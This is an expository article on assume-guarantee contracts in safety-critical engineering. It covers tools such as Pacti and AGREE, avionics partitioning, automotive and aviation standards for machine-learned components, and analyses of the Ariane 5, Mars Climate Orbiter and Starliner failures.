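Some requirements cannot be expressed as a contract made of two sets of behaviours. Suppose a box stores a secret bit and shows one bit on a display. If the displayed bit is random, it reveals nothing about the secret, and the box's behaviours are all four combinations of secret and displayed bit. If the box always displays the secret, it has only two behaviours, "secret 0, display 0" and "secret 1, display 1", and the random box has both of these too.

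The leaky box's behaviours are a subset of the random box's, so if the random box satisfies a contract's condition M ∩ A ⊆ G, the leaky box does too. A single run cannot reveal the leak, because a display of 1 is harmless if it would have been equally possible with the other secret. An inspector has to compare runs with different secrets. Security researchers call the requirement that secrets make no difference to what outsiders observe *non-interference*.

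Incer Romeo and his co-authors developed *hypercontracts* to express it. An ordinary guarantee is a set of acceptable behaviours, whereas a hypercontract's guarantee is a set of acceptable components, each judged by all its behaviours together, so the set can include the random box and exclude the leaky one. Its assumption is likewise a set of acceptable environments. Incer Romeo writes that hypercontracts can express every property that researchers know how to formalise, including those in security and machine learning, though these properties may still be hard to check. A practical drawback is that a buyer can no longer accept a replacement merely because it does nothing the old component could not do.

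An accuracy rate is also a property of many runs, so no single photograph can show that a pedestrian detector is right less than 97 percent of the time. Combining guarantees about accuracy rates requires rules for probabilities.

### What Pacti computes

Engineers could apply the rules above by hand to a sensor and a controller, but not to a system with hundreds of quantities. Pacti is an open-source Python program that does the algebra. The user lists each component's inputs and outputs and writes its assumptions and guarantees as linear inequalities. Assumptions may involve only inputs.

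*Pacti* works through an example in which two components form a chain. The first takes an input i, assumes i ≤ 2, and guarantees an output o ≤ i. The second takes o, assumes o ≤ 1, and guarantees an output p ≤ o. Pacti uses the first component's guarantee to rewrite the second's assumption as a condition on i. Because o can be as large as i, the condition becomes i ≤ 1. This makes i ≤ 2 redundant, and Pacti drops it. It then eliminates o from the guarantees, leaving a contract for the pair that assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees p ≤ i.

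Pacti reports an error when no condition on the inputs would be enough, as it would for the original speed sensor and the cruise controller. Incer and his co-authors got this error while composing two circuits that add binary numbers. The first circuit could receive 3.875 and 7.75, whose sum is 11.625, but its output had only three binary digits before the point, so it could not hold 8 or more. After they limited the inputs, the composition succeeded and gave bounds on the final value and its rounding error.

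Pacti can also compute a contract for a missing component from a contract for the whole system and one for a component that the designer already has. This operation is called the *quotient*. Suppose the system must accept i ≤ 1 and guarantee p ≤ 2i + 1, and the existing component accepts i ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ 2i. Pacti returns a contract that assumes o ≤ 2 and guarantees p ≤ o + 1. The designer can send that contract to a supplier who knows nothing about the rest of the system. Incer and his co-authors used the quotient to find the detection rates that a car's perception network would need.

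The exact formulas do not scale well because each composition adds terms that the next one must process. Pacti keeps the result short by leaving out quantities internal to the combined system, removing redundant inequalities, and discarding the terms for broken guarantees once it has used them. The result may be looser than the exact composition. This is safe because any system that satisfies a strict contract also satisfies a looser one. Pacti also tests refinement without computing ¬A, which would lengthen the formulas.

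These savings can make the result less precise. For a digital filter that takes a weighted average of three numbers, Pacti's method bounded the error at 0.769, while trying every combination of inputs gave an actual maximum of 0.688. The bound is about 12 percent too high because each component's contract allows for its own worst case, and the worst cases may never coincide. However, trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Three 8-bit inputs have 2^24, or nearly 17 million, combinations, and each extra bit per input multiplies that by eight. Incer and his co-authors call their calculation vastly more tractable, though their 2023 paper supports this with worked examples and gives no run times.

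The restriction to linear inequalities excludes some common components. Linear inequalities can describe a circuit that multiplies a signal by a constant, but not one that multiplies two varying signals. Even the condition that two robots on a grid must not collide is nonlinear, so Incer and his co-authors had to split it into four cases for each pair of robots. Pacti also does not compose components in a loop if their assumptions depend on each other's outputs, so it would reject the sensor and controller that rely on each other over acceleration. It does not check whether components satisfy their contracts either. If a supplier's sensor has an error of 0.8 m/s and its contract specifies 0.4, Pacti will still report that the sensor and the controller fit together.

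## Contracts in aircraft and car engineering

Pacti can check only contracts written as inequalities, but aircraft and car companies describe their components mostly in English and tables. Their engineers routinely do some of the same work as contracts when they document interfaces, keep programs that share a computer from disturbing one another, and list the assumptions behind a part that one company sells to another. Contracts that a computer can check are used mainly in research projects, though researchers have tried them on realistic designs.

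### Software errors on spacecraft

Much of the evidence that faults cluster at interfaces comes from spaceflight. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Lutz (1993) studied errors found during integration and system testing of the outer-planet spacecraft Voyager and Galileo. She classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. She traced each one from the program fault to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that let it through. These errors came most often from gaps between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about the software's interfaces with the rest of the system.

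A module with either kind of error can pass every test against its own specification. Lutz's sample favours such errors because programmers had already tested the modules separately and removed many ordinary coding mistakes. Her counts therefore don't measure the share of all programming errors that occur at interfaces. They are better evidence of the errors that remain after component testing, although they come from only two spacecraft.

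When NASA researchers rewrote the requirements for some spacecraft software in formal logic, they recorded 37 issues. Of these, 11 were undocumented assumptions, often about interfaces between modules or subsystems. One was that the software is executing a critical sequence of commands whenever the spacecraft is in a critical attitude.

Errors that appear after launch look different. *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, a small study by Lutz and Mikulski, examined how engineers changed the software requirements of seven spacecraft in response to anomalies in flight. To the researchers' surprise, the original requirements were rarely wrong. Engineers mostly added requirements to handle rare events or to compensate for hardware that had failed or was too limited. Comparing the original contracts with one another would not have exposed these gaps, because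 no contract mentioned the conditions that caused the anomalies.

### Interface documents and shared computers

Aircraft companies record interfaces in *interface control documents*, which typically list each signal that passes between two pieces of equipment, with its source, units, range, update rate and encoding. Both sides agree to the document, and neither may change it alone. For the water tank, such a document would have specified that the level is a percentage sent once a second. It would have prevented the flood only if it also had an entry for the age of the measurement, and if the controller's makers had checked that entry against their five-second rule.

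Such documents cover only the interfaces people know about. Rushby's *Compositional Assurance* warns about two other kinds. Engineers can overlook an interface that runs through the plant (the physical process under control), as the tank's makers overlooked the foam. They can also create one unintentionally when components share a resource or one of them fails.

Sharing a computer creates many unintended interfaces between programs. Aircraft designers traditionally gave each function its own computer, which kept faults apart but added weight and wiring. In *integrated modular avionics*, several functions run on one computer, so a program that runs too long can delay the others, and a program that writes to the wrong address can corrupt their data. *Partitioning* prevents both. The operating system gives each program fixed windows of processor time in a repeating schedule, and the hardware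 stops it from writing to other programs' memory. The ARINC 653 standard defines how programs and operating systems on such computers work together. DO-297, a guidance document from 2005, covers developing and certifying such systems.

Suppose a flap controller and a cabin-pressure monitor each need 6 milliseconds (ms) of processor time in every 10. Each meets its deadlines when its maker tests it on an otherwise idle computer. If they share a processor, they need 12 ms in every 10, so at least one will be late. If each program's contract states the assumption that the program receives 6 ms in every 10, the engineer scheduling the processor can see that both assumptions can't be met. If the monitor needs only 3 ms, the schedule can guarantee both programs their time, even if a fault sends the monitor into an endless loop.

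Rushby emphasises this last property. An integration framework such as partitioning guarantees some system properties without the components' cooperation, even if they are faulty or malicious. In an ordinary composition, the conclusion depends on every component meeting its guarantee. *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* treats the partitioning requirement as a form of non-interference, using mathematics from computer security, and applies this model to three candidate designs.

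### Certifying a component by itself

A supplier that has proved its software safe in one aircraft would like to reuse the proof in the next. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) explains that regulators certify whole aircraft and have no established basis for certifying a software component separately from its use in a particular aircraft. He proposes using assume-guarantee reasoning to create that basis.

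Rushby's main addition is to split each contract into normal and abnormal cases. An ordinary contract doesn't specify what a component does once its assumption is false, but a certifier has to know what happens when a neighbouring component breaks down. For example, a cruise controller could normally assume accurate speed readings. In the abnormal case, it would assume only that the sensor will stop sending or mark its readings as invalid, and it would guarantee to release the throttle. The certifier then has to establish that the component works safely, that its guarantees are true, and that its failures stay within the limits its neighbours allow for. If they exceeded those limits, one breakdown could set off another. The whole argument requires partitioning, since a failing program that can overwrite its neighbour's memory could cause failures that no list of abnormal cases covers.

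Regulators were slow to adopt the approach. Rushby wrote in *Compositional Certification*, a set of slides that postdates DO-297, that he knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed compositional assurance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Rushby called its advisory circular on reusable software components a weak mechanism for components, and DO-297 a weak mechanism for building up a certification in steps. The obstacle was that components might interact in unforeseen ways, so regulators examined the whole system and looked inside every component. This is expensive, but it may reveal interfaces that nobody wrote down, which comparing contracts can't do.

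### A flight control system in AGREE

AGREE, the Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment, is a free tool that lets engineers attach contracts, written as formulas, to a model of a system's architecture. The model is written in a standard notation, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language. AGREE then uses a *model checker*, a program that searches all possible runs for one that breaks a rule, to determine whether the contracts of the parts imply the contract of the whole. If they do not, it outputs a run that breaks the contract of the whole.

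AGREE also handles components that rely on each other. It divides time into steps, as Abadi and Lamport did, and allows a component's assumption to depend on any guarantee from earlier steps. Within a step, the components have a fixed order, and an assumption may depend only on guarantees from components earlier in that order. This prevents circular arguments in which two components justify each other in the same step.

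*Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) applies the tool to a design for NASA's simulated transport aircraft. Four identical flight control computers each send a signal to every set of actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces, and the four signals act together. If a computer's output fails, its signal drops to zero and the others multiply theirs by 4 divided by the number still working. After one failure, the three remaining signals rise to 4/3 of the command, so the average of all four still equals the command.

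Backes and colleagues modelled five kinds of component: the whole system, the flight control computer, and three programs inside each computer that select sensor values, calculate commands and adjust the outgoing signals. The components' contracts contained 32 guarantees in total. Some of the English requirements were too vague to use. One called for the system to "detect and mitigate" faults, and another for a certain score on the Cooper–Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how easily an aircraft handles. The researchers replaced these with exact conditions, such as a bound on the average signal to each actuator that holds however many components fail.

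The replacement requirement is weaker than the original. An aircraft whose average actuator signal is within bounds may still be unpleasant to fly, so proving the bound does not prove the handling score. The English wording can also go wrong when a requirement is replaced. Another replacement, as printed, requires the number of computers with a failed output program to decrease over time, while the matching formula requires the number of valid signals never to increase, which is nearly the opposite.

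Errors turned up at three stages of the work:

- **Writing the formulas.** One rule covered four redundant readings whose spread was less than a tolerance, and another covered a spread greater than it. Neither applied when the two were equal. If the tolerance is 2 and the readings are 10, 10, 11 and 12, the requirement allows any output at all.
- **Checking a design against its requirements.** When two redundant sensors disagreed, the requirement was to use the equivalent value from the satellite and inertial navigation unit. In one situation the design instead averaged that value with the sensor that agreed with it. The experts decided that the design was right and the requirement should change.
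- **Checking whether any component could satisfy the contract.** One requirement set an output's multiplier to 0 after a permanent failure of that output, and another set it to 1 after the link between the computers failed. No program can do both if both failures occur.

The last error is the same kind of conflict as the one between the speed sensor's function and safety teams. Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, report that the program had 17 English requirements. Neither the engineers who wrote them nor those who translated them into formulas noticed the conflict, which AGREE found automatically. The experts resolved it by giving the permanent failure priority.

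On a laptop, AGREE proved the contract for the whole system in 7 seconds and the contract for a flight control computer in 115 seconds. Since all four computers had the same contract, one proof covered them all. Backes and colleagues give no time for an analysis without composition, so the study doesn't show how much time composition saved.

People's time is a larger burden. Backes and colleagues spent much of their effort finding reasonable formulas for the English requirements, but they don't report the hours. They also began without descriptions of the component interfaces, and when these arrived, many of the formulas proved wrong. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) notes the same difficulty in the AGREE study and addresses it by writing detailed formal requirements from the start.

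The flight control study is good evidence that formal contracts expose mistakes in requirements, but weaker evidence that they prevent accidents. The aircraft model originally had no requirements, and other researchers wrote a set resembling those certification would need. Requirements for an aircraft in production go through more reviews, which might have caught some of these errors. In the examples that Backes and colleagues describe, the experts corrected the requirement, not the software.

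### Cars and trucks

Benveniste and his co-authors developed their contract theory in SPEEDS, a European research project in which aircraft and car companies worked with universities and research institutes. The project's engineers described each part as a "rich component", a single model with contracts attached for all its viewpoints.

Benveniste and colleagues later applied contracts to AUTOSAR, a software architecture that carmakers and suppliers standardise together so that programs from several companies can run on the same control unit. AUTOSAR specifies the form of the data that programs exchange. The researchers added timing contracts, using a car's exterior lighting as their example. A timing contract might assume that switch signals arrive at least 20 ms apart and guarantee a command to the lamp within 10 ms.

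A supplier cannot establish that guarantee from its own code alone. Control units in cars often run the most urgent task first, so a program's delay depends on the other programs on the same unit. If the lighting program needs 4 ms and one more urgent program needs 3 ms, the lamp command comes within 7 ms. If the carmaker adds another urgent program that needs 5 ms, the delay can reach 12 ms and break the guarantee, even though the lighting program has not changed. The supplier therefore needs an assumption about how much processor time other programs may take, and the carmaker has to show that it still holds each time it adds a program.

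Car companies already handle assumptions between buyer and supplier through ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A chip maker, for instance, usually develops a product before it knows which cars will contain it, so the standard allows it to develop a *safety element out of context*. The supplier assumes what the safety requirements will be and how the surrounding system will behave, for example that another device will cut the power within 10 ms of an error signal, and documents these assumptions for its customers. A buyer must then confirm that they hold in its vehicle. If one does not, somebody has to change the element or the system around it and assess the effect on safety.

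This is assume-guarantee reasoning in routine commercial use, except that people do the comparison by reading. A formal check would catch an assumption that a buyer overlooked in a long safety manual, but neither method catches an assumption that the supplier didn't realize it was making.

At the Swedish truck maker Scania, Mattias Nyberg and Jonas Westman used contract theory to organise the safety requirements that ISO 26262 demands. One example is the system that shows drivers how much fuel is left. Its software receives only a voltage from a sensor in the tank. If the software's contract could mention only that voltage and the number on the display, the software could satisfy it while the driver ran out of fuel. Westman and Nyberg therefore allow a contract to mention quantities beyond the component's own interface. The software can then guarantee that the display matches the fuel in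 the tank, assuming the sensor's voltage does. This makes accuracy an explicit requirement on the sensor's supplier. The office block's controller similarly needed an assumption about water instead of numbers.

### Standards for learned components

These practices assume that engineers can state what a component should do and trace each piece of it back to a requirement. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid probabilities of failure. Developers instead follow a process whose strictness depends on how bad a failure would be, with *development assurance levels* from A, for catastrophic effects, down to E. At the stricter levels, developers must show that their tests exercised the program's whole structure. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning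 Certification*, point out that this check loses its value for a neural network, because a single input uses every neuron to some degree and so gives 100 percent coverage.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write aviation standards, has been working on guidance for learned components since 2019. SAE calls the document ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation from that August, gave a publication target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. The committee missed that target, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will apply only to models that are trained on labelled examples beforehand and do not learn in service, and only up to level C. According to Bezzecchi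 and colleagues, the committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues set out an approach to inputs that they describe as a cornerstone of the future guidance. Developers must specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the component should work, by listing its parameters, the range of each and, where relevant, how often the values occur. A contract's assumption A covers only the ranges. The frequencies are a distributional assumption, which Pai also regards as a key requirement when defining the domain.

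Their example is a take-off component that accepts altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, and speeds up to Mach 0.4, or 40 percent of the speed of sound. Developers have too little data from airports below sea level to train a model for them, so the model covers only altitudes from sea level up. The code around the model has to detect lower altitudes and handle them another way. Kaakai and colleagues sort the data into six categories, and the table shows how these apply to the model's domain.

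| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | inside the domain and correct | Mach 0.3 at 2,000 feet |
| Edge case | one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Corner case | parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Outlier | outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet |
| Inlier | inside the domain because of a data error | 1,000 metres recorded as 1,000 feet |
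| Novelty | inside the domain only because its description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 2,000 feet with ice on the wings, if nobody listed ice |

A program can detect outliers by comparing each input with the ranges, but inliers and novelties pass that comparison, as the tank sensor's repeated 55 did. The comparison can also flag valid inputs. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a domain based on lighter aircraft would class their ordinary take-offs as outliers.

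The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency expects developers to show, among other things, that their data cover the domain of valid input values, and to describe what the model does with inputs outside that domain. The agency has already agreed on how to show compliance for one neural network, a level D Collins Aerospace function that only advises pilots on cruising altitudes.

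The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that the agency had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the agency's existing framework offers only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into an input domain for the learned component, and then for the network inside it. In a contract framework, this is the step where the car's assumption has to imply the sensor's.

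For cars, the corresponding document is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a document that precedes a full standard or stands in for one. It describes a framework in which developers derive safety requirements, consider the quality and completeness of their data, add architectural measures that limit the effect of failures, and collect evidence for an overall safety argument. The document thus deals with inputs mainly through data, and it does not cover the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. It includes interactions with AI outside the vehicle, such as a roadside system that detects objects, but not the development of that system. Developers of such a system can follow safety guidance written for their own field,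 or use ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference if none exists.

ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026, but both projects listed as its successors have the status "abandon". ISO dropped one of them, a proposed part on general requirements, on 16 March. The 2024 edition remains the published version.

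## Accidents caused by unmet interface assumptions

Engineers documented interfaces, reviewed designs and tested components long before tools such as AGREE existed, and systems still failed where their parts met. For a contract to prevent such an accident, four things have to happen:

1. Someone knows that the component depends on the assumption.
2. Someone writes the assumption down where the component's users will look.
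3. Someone checks that the real environment, including the neighbouring components, meets it.
4. If the check fails, or the assumption becomes false in operation, the response is safe.

The water tank failed at the first item on this list because the controller's makers never realised that they relied on fresh readings, so they had no assumption to write down or check. People knew much more in the three spaceflight failures below. Responding safely is also easier on the ground, where engineers can change the design, than in flight, where they need to have prepared a response.

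### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996, veered off its path about 40 seconds after ignition, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. The main computer uses these measurements to steer the rocket by swivelling its nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two inertial units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design, especially the software, was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

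The error occurred in alignment code that is needed only before launch. This code works out which way is down and which way is north, and it assumes that the rocket is standing still in a known place. On both Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight, when its results were meaningless. It did so because Ariane 4 controllers wanted to be able to stop the countdown in the last few seconds and restart it without repeating the normal alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch in a different sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

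One of the alignment results was the horizontal bias, a number related to the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. The program converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and 36.7 seconds after the ignition command the bias became too large to convert. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. The alignment code was due to stop running ten seconds after that.

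The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer used as if it were flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air broke it up.

The programmers had known that such conversions could fail, and had identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the processor's workload below a target of 80 percent. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the bias on Ariane 4 flights, but the Inquiry Board found that nobody had fully analysed what values it might take if the code ran after lift-off.

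The source code did not directly explain why the programmers had left the variables unprotected, and the volume of project documents unintentionally made the decision hard for outside reviewers to find. The specification of the inertial unit did not list the operating limits that followed from its design.

Nobody checked the assumption against the new rocket. The companies in the project had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier tested the unit rigorously, but never with that trajectory. The main contractor simulated complete flights at its own test facility, using software that imitated the inertial units. Engineers had planned to include the real units but changed the plan in 1992, because they considered the units fully tested and doubted that the facility could produce precise enough test signals. The Inquiry Board accepted these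 arguments as technically valid but thought it risky to assume that earlier tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the units for Ariane 5. The imitation units had the same weakness as the tank controller's test box, because they reproduced what their builders believed about the real units. When investigators later ran the real software with the trajectory of the lost flight, it failed in the same way.

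The specified response to an error made things worse. After any error, a unit had to report the failure, save the details and shut down its processor. Restarting the processor in flight was not useful because the attitude was too difficult to recalculate. This rule suits a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably healthy, but a design error affects both units at once. As in Benveniste et al.'s monitoring example, the design assumed that the two units would not both fail, and running identical software on them undermined that assumption.

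Ariane 5 was an interaction failure in the full sense, because the supplier had followed its specification, including the rule about shutting down. The Inquiry Board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best estimate. That advice can be dangerous, as in the tank example, where the sensor's best estimate was an old reading that looked new. A best estimate is safe only if the receiver can tell that it is an estimate and has a way to handle it, which is what Rushby's abnormal cases are for.

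### Would a contract have saved Ariane 5?

Within months of the 1996 Ariane 5 failure, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) argued in *Design by Contract* that contracts would probably have prevented it. They rejected the usual explanations because management had been careful, the Ada language could have caught the error, and leaving the variable unprotected had been correct for Ariane 4. They blamed the reuse of a module without a precise specification. They wrote that the requirement that the horizontal bias fit into 16 bits appeared in "an obscure part of a document" and nowhere in the code.

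Jézéquel and Meyer proposed a precondition on the conversion routine, requiring the horizontal bias to be no greater than a stated maximum. Programmers could switch such checks on during testing, which might have exposed the error, or leave them on in flight, though Jézéquel and Meyer thought the limit on processor workload would probably have ruled this out. They put most weight on reviews, in which they expected a competent team to compare every use of the routine with its precondition and see at once that Ariane 5 did not satisfy it. Meyer, whose company sold Eiffel, had a commercial interest in this conclusion.

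Ken Garlington, an engineer at Lockheed Martin who had worked on flight control software since 1984, argued in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997) that Jézéquel and Meyer had not shown that an assertion would have prevented the loss of Ariane 5, or that preventing it required one. An earlier draft, *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"* (Garlington, 1997), lists what would have had to go right for a review to catch the problem. The programmer would have had to write the assertion correctly. The reviewers would have needed the right expertise and enough knowledge of Ariane 5 to see the problem, and they would have had to read the code rather than the English documents and pick out this assertion from all the others.

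The programmers thought an overflow very unlikely, so they might never have written the assertion. If they had, they could have got it wrong, as Jézéquel and Meyer did in their own example. Their routine takes an integer as its input, but the failure happened during the conversion from floating point to integer, so the program would have stopped before it reached the check. Their precondition also sets no lower limit, so it would accept a negative number too large in magnitude to convert.

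It is also easy to choose the wrong maximum. Programs often scale a number to use the full range of a 16-bit integer. In Garlington's hypothetical example, a program scales the range −25 to 25 this way, so that 20 becomes 26,214 and 25 becomes 32,767. The correct maximum for the input is then 25. If a programmer wrote 32,767 instead, the assertion would look right but let through numbers the program could not convert.

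The missing Ariane 5 trajectory was a bigger obstacle. The supplier's reviewers did not have it, and tests with Ariane 4 data would not have violated the precondition. Leaving the check on in flight would have helped only if the system had a safe response to a failed check. The inertial units did detect the overflow, but the specified response led to the rocket's destruction.

Garlington had a simpler remedy, a full simulation with the real units and trajectory. It would very probably have caught the failure, which happened on a normal flight with no earlier fault, and a complete shutdown is hard to miss. In an online discussion in January 1997, he called the omission of this test the most disastrous mistake of the whole episode. He also thought that assertions have drawbacks. They take up time that engineers could spend on other checks. If programmers switch them off after testing, the program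 that flies runs at a different speed from the one they tested and may have timing faults that the tests could not reveal. He cites Nancy Leveson's book *Safeware* for the general point that simpler software tends to be safer.

Both sides were guessing how people would have behaved on a project they had not worked on, and neither had data from comparable projects. Garlington has the stronger case on the narrow question. A precondition has to be compared with the range of values that the environment will produce, and on Ariane 5 the companies had removed that range from the specification. His critique also quotes Jézéquel conceding that it was still an open question whether simple assertions would scale to a full mission-critical system.

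But this only counts against assertions in code. The Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits, and thought that such a declaration would have exposed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory. The declaration is a contract assumption, but it belongs in the specification, where the main contractor's engineers would have read it and could have compared it with the trajectory, which they had.

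There is also a better argument for writing limits into the code than the one Jézéquel and Meyer gave. An unprotected conversion is easy to overlook because nothing in the code marks it. If the project's rules had required programmers to write "no protection against overflow" beside each one, the safety reviewers would have had to approve it. The crash resulted from an error in the requirements, since the specification left out the trajectory. A new programming style is an odd remedy for that, but the comments would have given the reviewers a reason to ask about the trajectory, even if they might still have approved the conversions.

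### Mars Climate Orbiter

The Ariane 5 engineers never recorded the critical assumption where others would see it. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, on 23 September 1999 even though its team had clearly documented their own critical assumption.

The spacecraft used spinning flywheels to control its attitude. Sunlight pressing on its solar array gradually made them spin faster, so thrusters fired from time to time to let the wheels slow down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California used to work out the spacecraft's path.

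According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required the impulse of each thruster firing to be in newton-seconds, but the program that produced the file wrote it in pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons. If a firing delivered 44.5 newton-seconds, the file would contain 10, and the navigators' software would read that as 10 newton-seconds. The software therefore counted only 22 percent of the effect of each firing.

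Comparing the contracts would not have exposed this error, because both sides had agreed on newton-seconds. The program that wrote the file broke its guarantee, so the case counts as an interaction failure only if the programmers believed that some other specification applied. The investigators found that the programmers needed more training in using the specification. NASA (2009) adds in a later safety message that neither the programmers nor the testers had used the specification properly, and that there was no evidence of complete end-to-end testing.

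Other errors in the same files were easy to spot. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files because the format was wrong and the attitude data was incorrect. They relied on emails telling them when the thrusters were firing and estimated the effects themselves. Engineers had corrected the files by April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that the files understated the effect of the firings. A program often stops when a file has the wrong format, but a number in the wrong unit is still a valid number.

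The navigators had trouble finding the cause because they could directly measure the spacecraft's speed only along the line to Earth, and the thrusters pushed mainly across that line. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because the solar array was lopsided and sunlight turned the spacecraft more than it would have with a symmetrical array. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the effect but dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

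The spacecraft's own software calculated the firings correctly, in metric units, and routinely sent the resulting changes in speed to Earth. The navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The investigators thought that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have revealed the error. The navigators raised their concerns by email instead of using the formal system for reporting problems.

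As the spacecraft approached Mars, estimates of how low it would pass kept falling:

| Stage | Lowest altitude above Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, 15 September | 226 km |
| Estimates over the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before arrival | as low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude the team thought survivable | 80 km |
| Estimate after the loss, with correct units | 57 km |

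The mission plan allowed for an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbiter's path, and the team discussed it shortly before arrival. But they had not completed the analysis, tests or procedures for it, and the onboard arrival sequence left no time to send the commands and check the result. The manoeuvre might also have delayed the orbiter's work as a radio relay for Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land in December. The team did not perform it. Engineers discovered the factor of 4.45 error six days after losing contact.

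The interface assumption violated in the Mars Climate Orbiter accident was known and written down, but nobody checked the program against it, and the team was not ready to act as evidence of a problem grew. A statement in *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, a NASA press release republished by SpaceRef, attributes the loss to NASA's failure to detect the error rather than to the error itself.

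### Boeing's Starliner

Starliner, Boeing's capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, made its first flight in December 2019 without a crew. Its software scheduled manoeuvres using a mission timer set from the clock on its Atlas V rocket. NASA explains that the rocket sets this clock correctly in the terminal count, the final phase of the countdown. Because of a coding error, Starliner read the clock before the terminal count began, so its timer was wrong and it did not perform the right manoeuvres after leaving the rocket. According to Aerospace America, it used so much fuel that it could not reach the station, though it landed safely.

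Starliner's software read the time from the rocket's clock and assumed it was correct, but the clock was correct only from the terminal count onwards. A time can have the right format and units and still be wrong, as the tank sensor's reading of 55 was. Testing with a simulated rocket whose clock is always correct would not reveal the error.

After the timer problem, Boeing and NASA engineers looked for other phases of the flight in which a coding error could endanger the mission. They found an error in the sequence that separates the crew module from the service module, which is discarded before landing. Boeing described it as a fault in the software's valve mapping and said the team diagnosed and fixed it in flight. According to Space Daily's *NASA update on Starliner flight test review*, a copy of NASA's account, the correction ensured that the service module separated and was disposed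 of successfully.

Engineers found the wrong valve mapping only during the mission, but they told the people who could act on it, checked it against the sequence the capsule was about to carry out, and had time to correct it. They went looking because the timer had just failed, and might otherwise have discovered the error only when the service module separated.

NASA and Boeing's review produced 61 corrective and preventive actions for the two software errors. AVweb's *NASA, Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Review* reported that the completed review made 80 recommendations, which also covered an intermittent radio problem. The coding error explains why the timer was wrong, but not why the tests and reviews before the flight missed the error. In February 2025, after propulsion problems on a later crewed flight, NASA appointed an independent team to examine technical, organisational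 and cultural causes. Aerospace America reports that the team found earlier investigations of Starliner's problems had not reached the root causes or done enough about them.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

The systems theory behind the *STPA Primer* suggests a more general objection to contracts, which is that safety belongs to the whole system, so engineers cannot establish it from the properties of the parts. A contract also records only the interactions that someone foresaw, so it may omit the dangerous ones.

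The claim about foresight fits these three accidents rather poorly. In each one, the initial error passed through an interface that engineers had deliberately designed. Ariane's programmers knew that the horizontal bias could overflow and discussed it with their partners. The orbiter's engineers had specified the unit that the program got wrong. Starliner's designers intended the capsule to take its time from the rocket, and missed only when that time became correct. Engineers could have written each assumption as a line in a contract.

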